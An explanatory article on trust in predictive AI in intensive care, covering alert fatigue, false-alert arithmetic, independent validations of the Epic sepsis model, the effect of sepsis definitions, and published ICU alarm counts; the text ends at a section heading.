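# Trust in predictive AI in intensive care: alert fatigue, time pressure and wrong clinical decisions

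## Intensive care, its predictive models, and what trust in them means

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing or could fail within hours. Machines take over some of the work of those organs, and sensors measure the patient around the clock. Researchers use the resulting detailed electronic records to develop predictive models, which are software that turns a patient's recorded data into a risk score for a future event. That event is usually sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Research on AI in intensive care has grown steeply since about 2018, according to the 2026 review *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine*, while routine use remains limited.

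A model's prediction affects a patient's care only after a nurse or doctor sees it and decides what to do. Staff may ignore a good prediction, often because of alert fatigue, which means they respond more slowly or weakly to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. They may also follow a bad prediction because they have no time to check it.

### One hour on the unit

In this invented but ordinary example, a nurse is looking after two patients in neighbouring beds at three in the morning. One is a man of 70 who had bowel surgery two days ago. He is on a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into his lungs through a tube in the windpipe. The other is a woman of 66 who has nearly recovered from pneumonia and breathes on her own. Every hour the nurse records both patients' heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, temperature and urine output. A pump gives the man noradrenaline, a vasopressor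 (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). A dose that is much too high or too low is harmful. The nurse adjusts the dose in small steps to keep his blood pressure at the doctor's target.

Within the hour, the heart monitor sounds because a sticker has come loose, the ventilator because the man coughed, and the pump because its syringe is nearly empty. Only the pump needs immediate attention, since without noradrenaline the man's blood pressure could collapse in minutes. All three sounds are alarms, which bedside devices give, usually when one measurement crosses a fixed limit. An alert is a message from the record software or a predictive model, prompting a clinician to look at a patient. Clinicians receive alerts in addition to the alarms.

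The doctor covers all twelve beds. She is halfway through placing a line in a patient's neck vein when the emergency department rings to ask for a bed. She can leave a feeding plan or a follow-up scan until the morning round, but she cannot put off deciding whether to put a breathing tube into a tiring patient, start antibiotics for a suspected infection, or treat a falling blood pressure with more fluid or more vasopressor. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a 2025 overview of systematic reviews, similarly describes the whole specialty as making time-critical decisions under uncertainty, often with limited staff and capacity.

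Both of the nurse's patients have a trained person a few steps away and a monitor running all night, whereas a patient on an ordinary ward may go hours between checks. ICU staff may therefore already know about a problem that ward staff would first learn about from a warning.

### What the models predict and who sees the result

Models in intensive care also predict conditions other than sepsis. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) discuss a model for circulatory failure that combines data from several organ monitors and warns staff up to eight hours ahead. On test data it predicted 90% of the episodes, 82% of them more than two hours before they began. These figures measure sensitivity, the share of real events that a model catches, and do not show how many false alerts it gave.

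Other models forecast kidney injury. The 2025 review *Artificial intelligence for the prediction of postoperative complications in the critically ill* reports a study that compared one such model with clinicians. The model had an AUROC of 0.75 and the clinicians 0.80, so the clinicians ranked patients slightly better. AUROC is the probability that a random patient who will have the event gets a higher score than a random patient who will not, and 0.5 is chance. The study's conclusion was still that the model could add something, because physicians overestimated the risk.

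Many studies have examined models that predict death in ICU patients with sepsis, mostly using past records. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that many models had promising AUROC values, but that fewer studies had tested a model on outside data or followed patients forward in time. It concluded that the evidence does not yet show that these models are broadly ready for routine bedside use.

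Models also predict the need for intubation, the placing of a breathing tube, but even a nearly perfect forecast can leave staff with nothing useful to do. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that alerts the team when the probability of intubation in the next 48 hours passes 50%. The alert concerns a patient a week into recovery from septic shock, who looks well when a clinician examines them. Staff already take vital signs hourly, nobody would intubate a comfortable patient because of a forecast, and extra tests would probably change nothing.

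The output goes to nurses and doctors. It may be a number in the patient's record that staff see only if they open the right screen, or a message that interrupts them once the score reaches a set threshold. Some hospitals have someone review the output first. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Sepsis Watch* programme, in which a rapid response nurse does this and escalates where necessary, so that the bedside team does not receive unreviewed alerts. As Starke and colleagues note, patients in intensive care will rarely deal with the software themselves, though their families might receive information from it.

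The AI that ICU staff encounter is often something other than a predictive model. In the 2026 survey *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, 36.8% of roughly 510 respondents regularly encountered AI at work. About 68% had encountered closed-loop ventilation, in which the ventilator adjusts its own settings, at least once, but only 13% had encountered a decision support system. Much of the profession has therefore yet to form a view of predictive alerts from experience.

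### Recommending a treatment

A treatment recommender is software that proposes an action, such as a drug dose, while a risk score leaves the treatment to the clinician. The best-known recommender in intensive care is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The AI Clinician is meant for adults in intensive care who have sepsis, with or without septic shock, in which fluid alone no longer maintains blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 article on accountability and safety, describes the traditional treatment as choosing a target for mean arterial pressure (usually above 65 mmHg), giving intravenous fluid until it brings no further improvement (commonly at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight), and then starting a vasopressor if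 shock persists. The right balance between fluid and vasopressors is disputed, and the AI Clinician makes this choice.

Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest final reward. They took 17,083 ICU admissions with sepsis from one American teaching hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour blocks. Each block contained 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and the treatments given. The program sorted the blocks into 750 patient states, according to the 2023 study *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each action combined one of five fluid dose ranges with one of five vasopressor dose ranges, giving 25 possible actions. The program received a reward if the patient survived to 90 days and a penalty if the patient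 died, on a scale from −100 to +100. For each state s, it recommends the action a with the highest Q(s, a), which is the expected final reward if action a is followed by the best available choices.

The team then tested the program on records of 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, and estimated an average value of 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have received one 30% of the time under its advice. Mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses happened to match the program's.

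That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because no patient in the study received a dose on the program's recommendation. Doctors give unusual doses to unusual patients, who often differ in ways the record does not capture and may die more often whatever the dose. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called for a prospective trial.

Staff usually have a harder time knowing whether to trust a recommender than a risk score. They learn within a day or two whether a forecast of kidney injury was right, and can keep a rough tally. They cannot check a recommended dose this way, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other dose. Vinnakota and colleagues give the example of an imagined program that adjusts ventilator settings to reduce deaths at 90 days. The bedside team would have no ground truth for judging whether its advice on a given night was good.

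### Where the evidence comes from

Predictive software is common in hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of the non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States that answered an official survey used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals with any predictive AI in 2023, 92% used it to forecast inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 43% used it to recommend treatments. Both shares were similar in 2024. The survey covers whole hospitals and counts models that predict missed appointments, so the 71% is not an estimate of use in ICUs.

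*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a 2025 systematic review, examined 1,263 studies of AI in intensive care and found that 74% were still in early development. Only 25 (2%) had reached clinical integration.

Most of the evidence on what happens once alerts reach staff comes from sepsis models, and researchers tested most of these outside intensive care. The tools that Nguyen and colleagues review are typical: one screened every inpatient in a 255-bed community hospital, another ran in the emergency department of an academic health system, and a telemedicine service covered five emergency departments. ICU records are rich enough to train models on, but some studies found that sepsis prediction improved outcomes little in the ICU compared with wards and emergency departments, according to the 2025 review *Artificial intelligence for improving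 decision-making in bacterial infection management*. The review attributes this to a likely ceiling effect, since ICU patients already get close monitoring and frequent treatment. Results from wards are therefore weak evidence of how much a model would help ICU patients, and probably of how ICU staff would respond to it.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to go wrong

Research on trust in machines is older than these models and comes largely from aviation, shipping and industry. The standard account is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which in a hospital means acting on a model's output.

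Trust and reliance can differ because several steps lie between them. In Lee and See's scheme, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. They give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but does not have the time. The nurse with the empty syringe is in that position when a sepsis alert appears. The reverse also happens: a doctor who thinks little of a model may still follow it because hospital policy requires a response. Counting the alerts that staff acted on is therefore a poor way to measure trust, and a questionnaire about trust does not reliably predict what staff will do. The 18 experts on Starke and colleagues' panel drew the distinction differently, defining trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task, which is already close to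 reliance.

Lee and See argue that trust should match what the system can do, a match they call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an update halves a model's false alerts and the nurses' trust in it doesn't change, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of a system. With high specificity, a doctor might trust a vendor's kidney model and doubt its sepsis model.

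The usual terms for the behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 separated misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring properly or biases their decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system unchecked for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so risked losing their benefits.

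Either error can injure a patient. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for the woman with pneumonia, whose heart rate has risen and whose blood pressure has dropped. In one case the alert is wrong, and the real cause is a failing heart. The doctor, busy with the neck line, accepts the alert and orders the usual fluid, about two litres for a woman of 70 kilograms. Her heart cannot pump the extra volume, fluid backs up into her lungs, and by four o'clock she needs a ventilator. In the other case the alert is right, because a new infection has entered her blood through a drip. The nurse has closed four false alerts since midnight and closes this one too. By the time antibiotics start at the morning round, she is in septic shock. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

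The doctor in the first version makes a commission error, doing something wrong because the system advised it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when no alert fires and the staff assume that the patient is well. Both are forms of over-reliance and can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The nurse's mistake is under-reliance, rejecting output that was right.

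Sorting staff into those who trust too easily and those who refuse to trust would be a mistake. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, note that research has often found both under-use and over-reliance among human operators. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They trace the problem to designers as much as to users, because whoever sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed events often fails to consider how rare the event is.

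## How a risk score becomes an alert, and why most alerts are false

Sepsis begins in only a few of every hundred hospital stays, so even a fairly accurate model sends most of its alerts about patients who will not develop it. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Most tests of the model pooled patients from emergency departments, wards and intensive care, so figures for ICU patients alone are scarce.

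### From recorded data to an alert

A model can use only what staff and machines have entered in the record. The second version of the Epic model, released in 2022, uses the patient's age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports that the developers started with 900 candidate variables and ended with 66 features. The model combines these features with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

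A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Each health system chooses its own threshold for sending an alert.

Suppose the hospital treating the woman with pneumonia has set its threshold at 35. Her heart rate climbs from 88 to 112, and the nurse records it at three o'clock. At a quarter past three her score rises from 22 to 38, and an alert appears in her record. If the nurse had been busy with the other patient and entered the heart rate an hour later, the alert would have come an hour later too.

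Missing data can also make a score unusable. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and their co-workers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients, for whom the model could give no reliable warning, made up 9.8% of septic stays at one health system and 30.1% at another.

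### Why a rare event produces false alerts

Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom the model triggers no alert. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity, because the model catches fewer real cases. The AUROC summarises how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds.

A nurse reading an alert needs to know something else, namely how likely the alert is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted event. It depends on prevalence, which here means the share of stays in which sepsis occurs:

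PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all stays that produce a true alert, and the denominator is that share plus the share that produce a false one.

At the University of Michigan, the second version had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, and sepsis occurred in 4.1% of stays. Among 1,000 such stays, 41 involve sepsis, of which the model flags about 25 and misses about 16. It also flags 17% of the 959 stays without sepsis, or about 163. Staff therefore receive alerts for about 188 stays, of which about 25 involve sepsis, a PPV of about 13%.

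At a specificity of 83%, false alerts outnumber true ones by more than six to one, because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 23 to one. For half the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity and prevalence, specificity would have to be about 97.4%.

The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a model can have an excellent AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TREWS, another American sepsis warning system. It had an AUROC of 0.97 in internal testing and 0.88 in prospective use, with a PPV of about 27%.

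A hospital can raise the PPV by setting a higher threshold, but the model then misses more cases. Dutta's team tested this trade-off on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, where the second version of the model ran without clinicians seeing the scores. An encounter is one hospital visit or stay, including emergency visits that end with the patient going home. At a threshold of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82.4% of septic patients with a PPV of 11.4%. More than a fifth of all encounters reached that score. At a sensitivity of 60%, the PPV was 20%. It never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

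### The first version at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which is roughly a weighted sum of the patient's data with a limit on how large the weights can grow. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

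The best-known independent test of the model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged nearly one patient in five. It caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its PPV).

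If staff had responded only to the first alert on each patient, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Papareddy's review cites a figure of about 109 alerts per true case from the same study, which is higher because it includes repeated alerts.

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, explained why the two AUROCs differed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies and removed scores issued after a clinician had stepped in. Singh attributed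 the gap to different definitions of sepsis onset, not to a mistake in Epic's analysis, but he considered Epic's definition of little use to a hospital.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first version across three outside studies and 922,754 patients, so the poor result at Michigan was not just bad luck at one site.

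### The second version in four health systems

The 2021 figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced, although many hospitals still run it. The largest test of the replacement is the February 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

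| Health system | Stays with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC per stay | Specificity per stay | PPV per stay | PPV per prediction, next 4 hours | Evaluations per true case, next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 13% | 2% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 26% | 2% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 25% | 4% | 24 |
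| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 20% | 2% | 43 |

The second version did better than the first at every site. Over the same encounters and at the same sensitivity, the first version had a PPV of 7 to 14%, and the second had a PPV of 13 to 26%. For patients the second version flagged correctly, the median warning time before sepsis ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours.

At Michigan, the first version had a specificity of 0.83 and a PPV of 12% in the 2021 study. In 2026, the second version had the same specificity and a PPV of 13%, while sensitivity rose from 33% to 60%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the hospital catches more cases and that most alerts are still false.

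The thresholds also differed widely. A score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan or Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The hospitals were using its alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so a false alert could have helped cause a patient to be recorded as having it. A large distortion is less likely because the team found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and all four systems had already used the old version's alerts.

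### Counting stays and counting predictions

The table gives two very different PPVs for the same model because researchers calculated them in two ways. At the encounter level, they judge the model once per hospital stay. If the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, even days earlier, the stay counts as a true positive. At the prediction level, they judge every score the model issues. A score above the threshold counts as a true positive only if sepsis begins within a set time afterwards, such as four hours.

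If a patient's score stays high from Monday and sepsis develops on Thursday, that counts as one true alert at the encounter level but as three days of false alerts at the prediction level. Results also look better when they are measured over a longer period. The four health systems needed 21 to 35 evaluations per true case over 12 hours, but only four to eight over the whole stay.

The model made a median of 93 predictions per patient at Michigan, and 299 or more for a quarter of patients. No nurse would examine the same patient every 15 minutes, so the figure of 69 evaluations per true case overstates the work a hospital would ask for. The encounter-level figure understates that work if staff keep receiving alerts on the same patient, but it suits a decision that staff make once, such as adding someone to a sepsis watchlist.

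Tuttle's team applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalizations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, between August and October 2024. The second version was running silently, without local tuning, and the team used a threshold of 25. When they judged it once per stay, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged each prediction separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

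For the first count, the researchers took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, and each other patient's highest score during the entire stay. This method depends on knowing when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside can know in advance. It also discards every false alert from septic patients before those eight hours. And it favours the model because patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with it, which left little time for false alerts.

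For the second count, the researchers checked the scores every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

An AUROC of 0.62 is low even for a prediction-level result. The four-system study found 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours, and Dutta's team found 0.84 over eight. Local tuning probably explains part of the difference, since both of those studies used tuned models. The method may explain another part, because the Tufts researchers compared patients with others at the same hour of their stay, so the higher rate of sepsis soon after arrival could not raise the AUROC. PPV differed much less, at 2 to 5% per prediction in both the Tufts and the four-system data for periods of 4 to 12 hours.

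### What silencing does to accuracy

Hospitals often reduce repeat alerts by silencing, which blocks further alerts on a patient for a set time after one fires, whether or not those alerts are true. In the four-system study, alerts were most frequent immediately after admission and then declined. A simulated eight-hour silence cut the total substantially, but the PPV remained low.

At Tufts, the same simulated rule made the model worse at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Its prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

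The timing of sepsis explains why. At Tufts, 72.4% of septic patients developed sepsis within 12 hours of arrival. Alerts were also most frequent early on, with 13.6% of predictions reaching the threshold in the first two hours, compared with about 2 to 3% afterwards. Many patients who would later develop sepsis set off an alert too early, and no further alerts followed during the hours when one would have been useful.

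In a hypothetical case, a man's score crosses the threshold at 1 a.m. and sepsis begins at 11 a.m. If an alert counts as true only when sepsis begins within eight hours, the 1 a.m. alert is false. An alert from 3 a.m. onward would be true, but the system sends no more alerts until 9 a.m., so staff lose six of the eight hours in which a correct warning was possible.

The harm in practice could be smaller, because a doctor who examined the man at one o'clock might have kept checking on him all night, and a simulation on past records cannot include that. The result also comes from a preprint that covered one regional health system and used an untuned model. Still, a hospital that chooses a silencing period by how many alerts it removes could miss this side effect.

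### Whether sicker patients yield better alerts

If false alerts come from the rarity of sepsis, they should make up a smaller share of alerts in an intensive care unit where sepsis is common. By the PPV formula, with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, raising the prevalence from 4.1% to 20% would raise the PPV from 13% to 47%.

That calculation assumes that specificity stays at 0.83 as patients get sicker, but it usually falls. The man recovering from bowel surgery has a fast heart rate, a raised white cell count and blood pressure that needs support, yet he may have no infection. He resembles a septic patient to a model trained on a mixed hospital population.

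The age groups in the Tufts data show the two effects cancelling out:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but the oldest group's PPV was lower. The model flagged nearly a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. If specificity in this group had matched the middle group's 91.1%, the PPV would have been about 36%. Age is only a rough proxy for severity of illness, but comparisons between hospitals suggest the same pattern.

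University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's first version covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. In figures Patel's team obtained from that study, the model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at one where 4% did. The second version follows a similar pattern in the four-system table. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but the model's PPV was higher at MetroHealth because it wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 17% at Michigan.

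Dutta's team measured the second version separately by unit, which few others have done. Over eight hours, the prediction-level AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to a narrower range of risk among patients. Emergency department patients have anything from sprained ankles to septic shock, so they are easy to rank. Nearly everyone in an ICU has abnormal measurements and a raised risk, so their scores are close together.

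*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) compared septic and non-septic episodes on 61 variables at a 450-bed hospital in Mallorca, Spain. In the emergency department, 58 of the 61 differed significantly between the two groups. In intensive care only 23 did, and heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and white cell count were not among them. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only variable that differed significantly between the groups in all nine departments studied. Some of this contrast may reflect sample size, since a department with fewer patients needs a larger difference to reach significance.

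The same group's model, BIAlert, had an AUROC of 0.975 in the emergency department and 0.857 in critical care, where its sensitivity was 0.845 and its specificity 0.668. Putting the critical care figures into the formula gives a PPV of 13% if 5.6% of patients develop sepsis, a rate that Dutta's team cites from an American ICU study of another model, and 39% if 20% do. The PPV could therefore be higher in an ICU where sepsis is very common than on an ordinary ward, but a third of the ICU patients without sepsis would still trigger alerts.

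The number of alerts can also rise very quickly when hospitals have sicker patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the first version's alerts around the arrival of COVID-19, allowing at most one per patient per day. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not check how many alerts were right. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

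### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

No blood test settles whether a patient has sepsis. Researchers infer it from the record, and their choice of rule affects how accurate a model appears. Dutta's team scored the same predictions against three rules in common use:

- Sepsis-3, which most researchers use, requires a suspected infection together with new organ dysfunction.
- SEP-1, which the federal government uses to judge hospital quality, relies on an older set of signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction.
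- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

The encounter-level AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Adult Sepsis Event. But the PPV was highest under Sepsis-3, at 11.4%, compared with 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under the Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 identified sepsis in only 1.2% of encounters, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3, so true alerts were rarer under SEP-1 despite its higher AUROC. A vendor and a critic could each quote an accurate figure from this study and appear to disagree about the model.

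Even a single definition of sepsis can be read in different ways. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) used past records from intensive care units in Boston to compare three readings of when sepsis begins under Sepsis-3: when organs start to fail, when doctors first suspect infection, or whichever comes first. They trained three types of model on each reading. Changing the reading moved the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by 1 to 5. The weakest model on the easiest reading (0.844) outperformed the strongest model on the hardest (0.829). Most of the effect arose because each reading excluded different patients for developing sepsis soon after admission.

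Such differences make published averages a poor guide for any one hospital. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reported a pooled AUROC of 0.926 across 22 studies of models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead. The 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain a new study's result, was 0.685 to 0.986.

A model can also look accurate because its scores reflect what doctors already suspect. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders cultures, lactate or antibiotics, those orders enter the record, and a model may raise its score in response. The resulting alert is correct but useless, because the doctor already suspects sepsis. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Dutta's team cites a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues in which that version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers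 kept only scores from before treatment began.

The second version loses less accuracy in such tests. In the four-system study, measuring against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. This suggests that some of the model's accuracy still depends on a doctor already being worried enough to order the test.

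These checks cannot cover patients whose sepsis doctors missed altogether. The four-system study used a version of Sepsis-3 that counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a model correctly flagged someone whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, the study would have recorded a false alert.

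## How frequent alarms and alerts change the response to the next one

Most of the bedside alarms a nurse hears during a shift require no action from her. These alarms affect how much attention she has left for a sepsis alert, and the false alerts she has already seen affect how likely she is to believe it. Research on this problem began with device alarms, and most direct observations from intensive care are still about them.

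### Counting the alarms

Published counts of ICU alarms differ by a factor of up to 15. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 to 400 alarms per bed per day. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 820 per patient per day, rising to 1,503, and cites a 2024 paper about an adult ICU in Dammam, Saudi Arabia. Neither team counted alarms itself.

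The lower range has changed meaning as authors have repeated it. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives it as 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives it as 150 to 400 per patient per nursing shift, which is twice the rate if the shift lasts 12 hours. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026) gives 150 to 400 as the total number of alarms a paediatric nurse faces in a shift.

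Two studies give much more reliable counts because they used complete monitor logs. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every monitor alarm in five adult ICUs in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, but only 381,560 of them made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. The rest were silent text messages on the screen, and including them raises the figure to about 1,250. The result can therefore fall near the bottom or the top of the published range, depending on whether silent alarms are counted.

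Sinno, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate in intensive care*, analysed logs from eight adult ICUs in Berlin and found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day. They excluded technical alarms, such as those for a disconnected sensor, which made up 31% of the San Francisco total. Their figure is also a median, which a few patients with very many alarms cannot raise as they can a mean. Daily counts ranged from 1 to 9,438.

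Neither study counted alarms from infusion pumps. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, included them in 40 hours of observation in a coronary care unit. Of the 426 alarms recorded, 199 came from equipment other than the monitors, such as pumps and ventilators. Alarm counts also differ between units in the same hospital. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital that found a mean of 350 alarms per bed per day overall and 771 in one ICU.

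| Source | Setting | Alarms included | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues | Five adult ICUs, San Francisco | Monitor alarms with a sound | Mean 187 per occupied bed per day |
| Drew and colleagues | The same ICUs | All monitor alarms, including silent messages | Mean of about 1,250 per occupied bed per day |
| Sinno and colleagues | Eight adult ICUs, Berlin | Alarms about the patient's condition, without technical or pump alarms | Median 119 per patient per day |

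Alarm limits also affect how often alarms sound. One San Francisco patient had a permanently irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

The best single estimate of what a nurse hears is probably 187 monitor alarms per patient per day, although it comes from one hospital that had already restricted which alarms made a sound. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one of their monitors about every four minutes through a 12-hour shift, in addition to alarms from pumps and neighbouring beds.

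### What "80 to 99% false" means

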